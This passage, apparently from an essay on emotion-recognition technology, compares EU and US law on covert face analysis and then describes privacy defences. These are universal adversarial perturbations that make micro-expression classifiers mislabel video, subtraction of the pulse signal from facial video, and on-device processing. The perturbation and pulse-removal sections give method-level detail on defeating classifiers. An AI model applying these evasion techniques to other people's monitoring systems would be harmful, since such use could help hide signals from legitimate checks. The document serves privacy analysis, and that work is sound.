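In the EU, police can work covertly where national law permits it, and the AI Act doesn't apply to national security. According to the European Commission, the Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a dinner guest who uses smart glasses to infer the other guests' feelings has no duty under the Act to tell them. Nor would the viewers in Prégent's scenario who pointed their phones at a minister have a duty under the Act to tell the minister.

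The AI Act does not cover officers who watch faces without AI, as the TSA's did. This exclusion is reasonable if the worry is mass surveillance, since officers can watch only so many people, but it is harder to defend if the worry is unreliable inference.

American law permits more covert use. Shops and advertisers can analyse faces without notice in many states, and so can government agencies unless a specific rule prohibits it. The Constitution may limit the use of some sensors. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera, but that decision concerned activity inside the home. Courts have not settled whether measuring a stranger's pulse in an airport queue counts as a search.

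### Whether the rules cover the right uses

Critics of the AI Act complain that it leaves out the places where people have least power to refuse, and the Act's own reasoning supports them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* justifies distrust of emotion recognition by its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are shortcomings on three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set. Software that is too unreliable to judge employees doesn't become reliable when it is used on suspects. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and that imbalance is greater in a police cell.

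Neither SPOT nor iBorderCtrl produced convincing evidence of benefits, and the Act allows police to use such tools without first providing that evidence. Governments could argue that a less reliable tool may be worth using because preventing serious crime is more important than measuring staff morale, but this would be a good argument only if the tool had demonstrated benefits.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems generally and calling the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". In emotion recognition, for example, the European Commission would class a smartwatch that tracks its owner's mood as high-risk even if only the owner sees the results. A small company that wanted to help people manage stress would face much the same requirements as one that sold software to the police.

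This criticism has some merit, because a watch that reports only to its owner doesn't override anyone's wish to hide a feeling. But the high-risk duties haven't started, so they can have stopped products only where companies anticipated them. A mood watch that couldn't pass an accuracy test also wouldn't help its owner much. The more serious loss is at work, where the ban could stop an employer from providing a useful tool even if employees controlled all the data.

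### Altering video so that classifiers fail

People who don't trust the law to protect them can try to spoil the data. One method adds tiny changes to a video that people barely notice but that make software choose the wrong label. If f is the classifier and x is a video clip, the aim is to find a pattern of changes δ such that:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for as many clips as possible, with every change in δ no larger than ε

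The limit ε keeps the changes faint. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with a brightness of 120 stays between 112 and 128. A "universal" pattern works on many different clips, so the software can prepare it once instead of calculating a new one for each video.

In May 2022, researchers at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, presented a single visual pattern designed to fool micro-expression software across different footage. They tested it on two widely used datasets, against programs that spot micro-expressions and programs that recognise them. They reported that the pattern was hard to see, had a high rate of causing misclassification, and also worked against neural networks it wasn't designed to fool. The last result matters because someone on a video call usually won't know which program the other side is running.

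The result is encouraging, but making a recognition program fail doesn't always protect the person in the clip. These programs already mislabel many clips, and a wrong label can do more harm than the right one. If the pattern changed a calm applicant's label from "neutral" to "contempt", it would leave her worse off. A safer defence would push every clip towards "neutral".

The person also has to alter the video before anyone else receives it. She can do this on her own computer during a video call, or before she posts a clip online. A traveller can't do it at the border, because the border agency owns the camera.

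The defence is also unlikely to survive a determined opponent. A company can run the alteration software on its own training clips, keep the original labels, and retrain its model until the pattern no longer affects its output. It may also be able to weaken the pattern by blurring or compressing the video. Tools that alter photographs to defeat face recognition have the same weakness. An altered video protects the person who posts it only if it defeats every model later run on it, so the defence is more useful for a live call that nobody records than for a video that stays online.

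### Removing the pulse from video

A pulse is easier to remove than an expression, because it can go without visibly changing the face. Software first estimates the pulse from the skin's colour, as a camera-based monitor does. It then subtracts the estimated rhythm:

new colour = original colour − pulse component

Suppose the average green value of a woman's cheek rises and falls between 119.5 and 120.5 with each heartbeat. The software is meant to hold it at 120. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the software makes the largest correction, half a level, by raising or lowering about half the pixels by one level. It can also add a false rhythm, such as 70 beats a minute, so that a heart-rate monitor displays a plausible number instead of an error.

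The woman again needs control of the video before it leaves her device. A video-call company could also apply the defence for all its users, which would protect people who had never heard of the problem but would require them to trust the company.

Removing the pulse signal from a video is more likely to work against a retrained model than adding an adversarial pattern. The pattern disrupts the program's analysis but leaves the expression in the video, whereas a pulse signal that is completely gone can't be recovered by further training. Removing all of it is difficult, however. Blood reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times, so one correction for the whole face leaves traces. The head also moves very slightly with each heartbeat, and changing the skin's colour doesn't remove that movement. A new model could learn to use whatever remains, so a fair test would train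 one on videos already altered by the defence.

Removing the pulse from a video does nothing against radar, which measures the chest directly.

### Processing on the device

A phone or watch can also analyse its owner's signals itself, delete the recording, and send out only the result or nothing at all. This keeps the recording private, but any result that is sent can still reveal the emotion. If an employer's laptop analysed a worker's face locally, deleted the video and sent her manager the word "distressed", it would have exposed what she wanted to hide. The protection therefore depends on who decides which results leave the device, and on a work laptop that is usually the employer.

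Deleting recordings gives strong protection against later models, because a company can't run them on video that no longer exists. But the company may be able to change the software on the device. An update could replace a program that detected drowsiness with one that inferred anger, using the same camera and sending no more video than before. The owner would need to be able to refuse the update, or at least have someone independent check what the new program reports.
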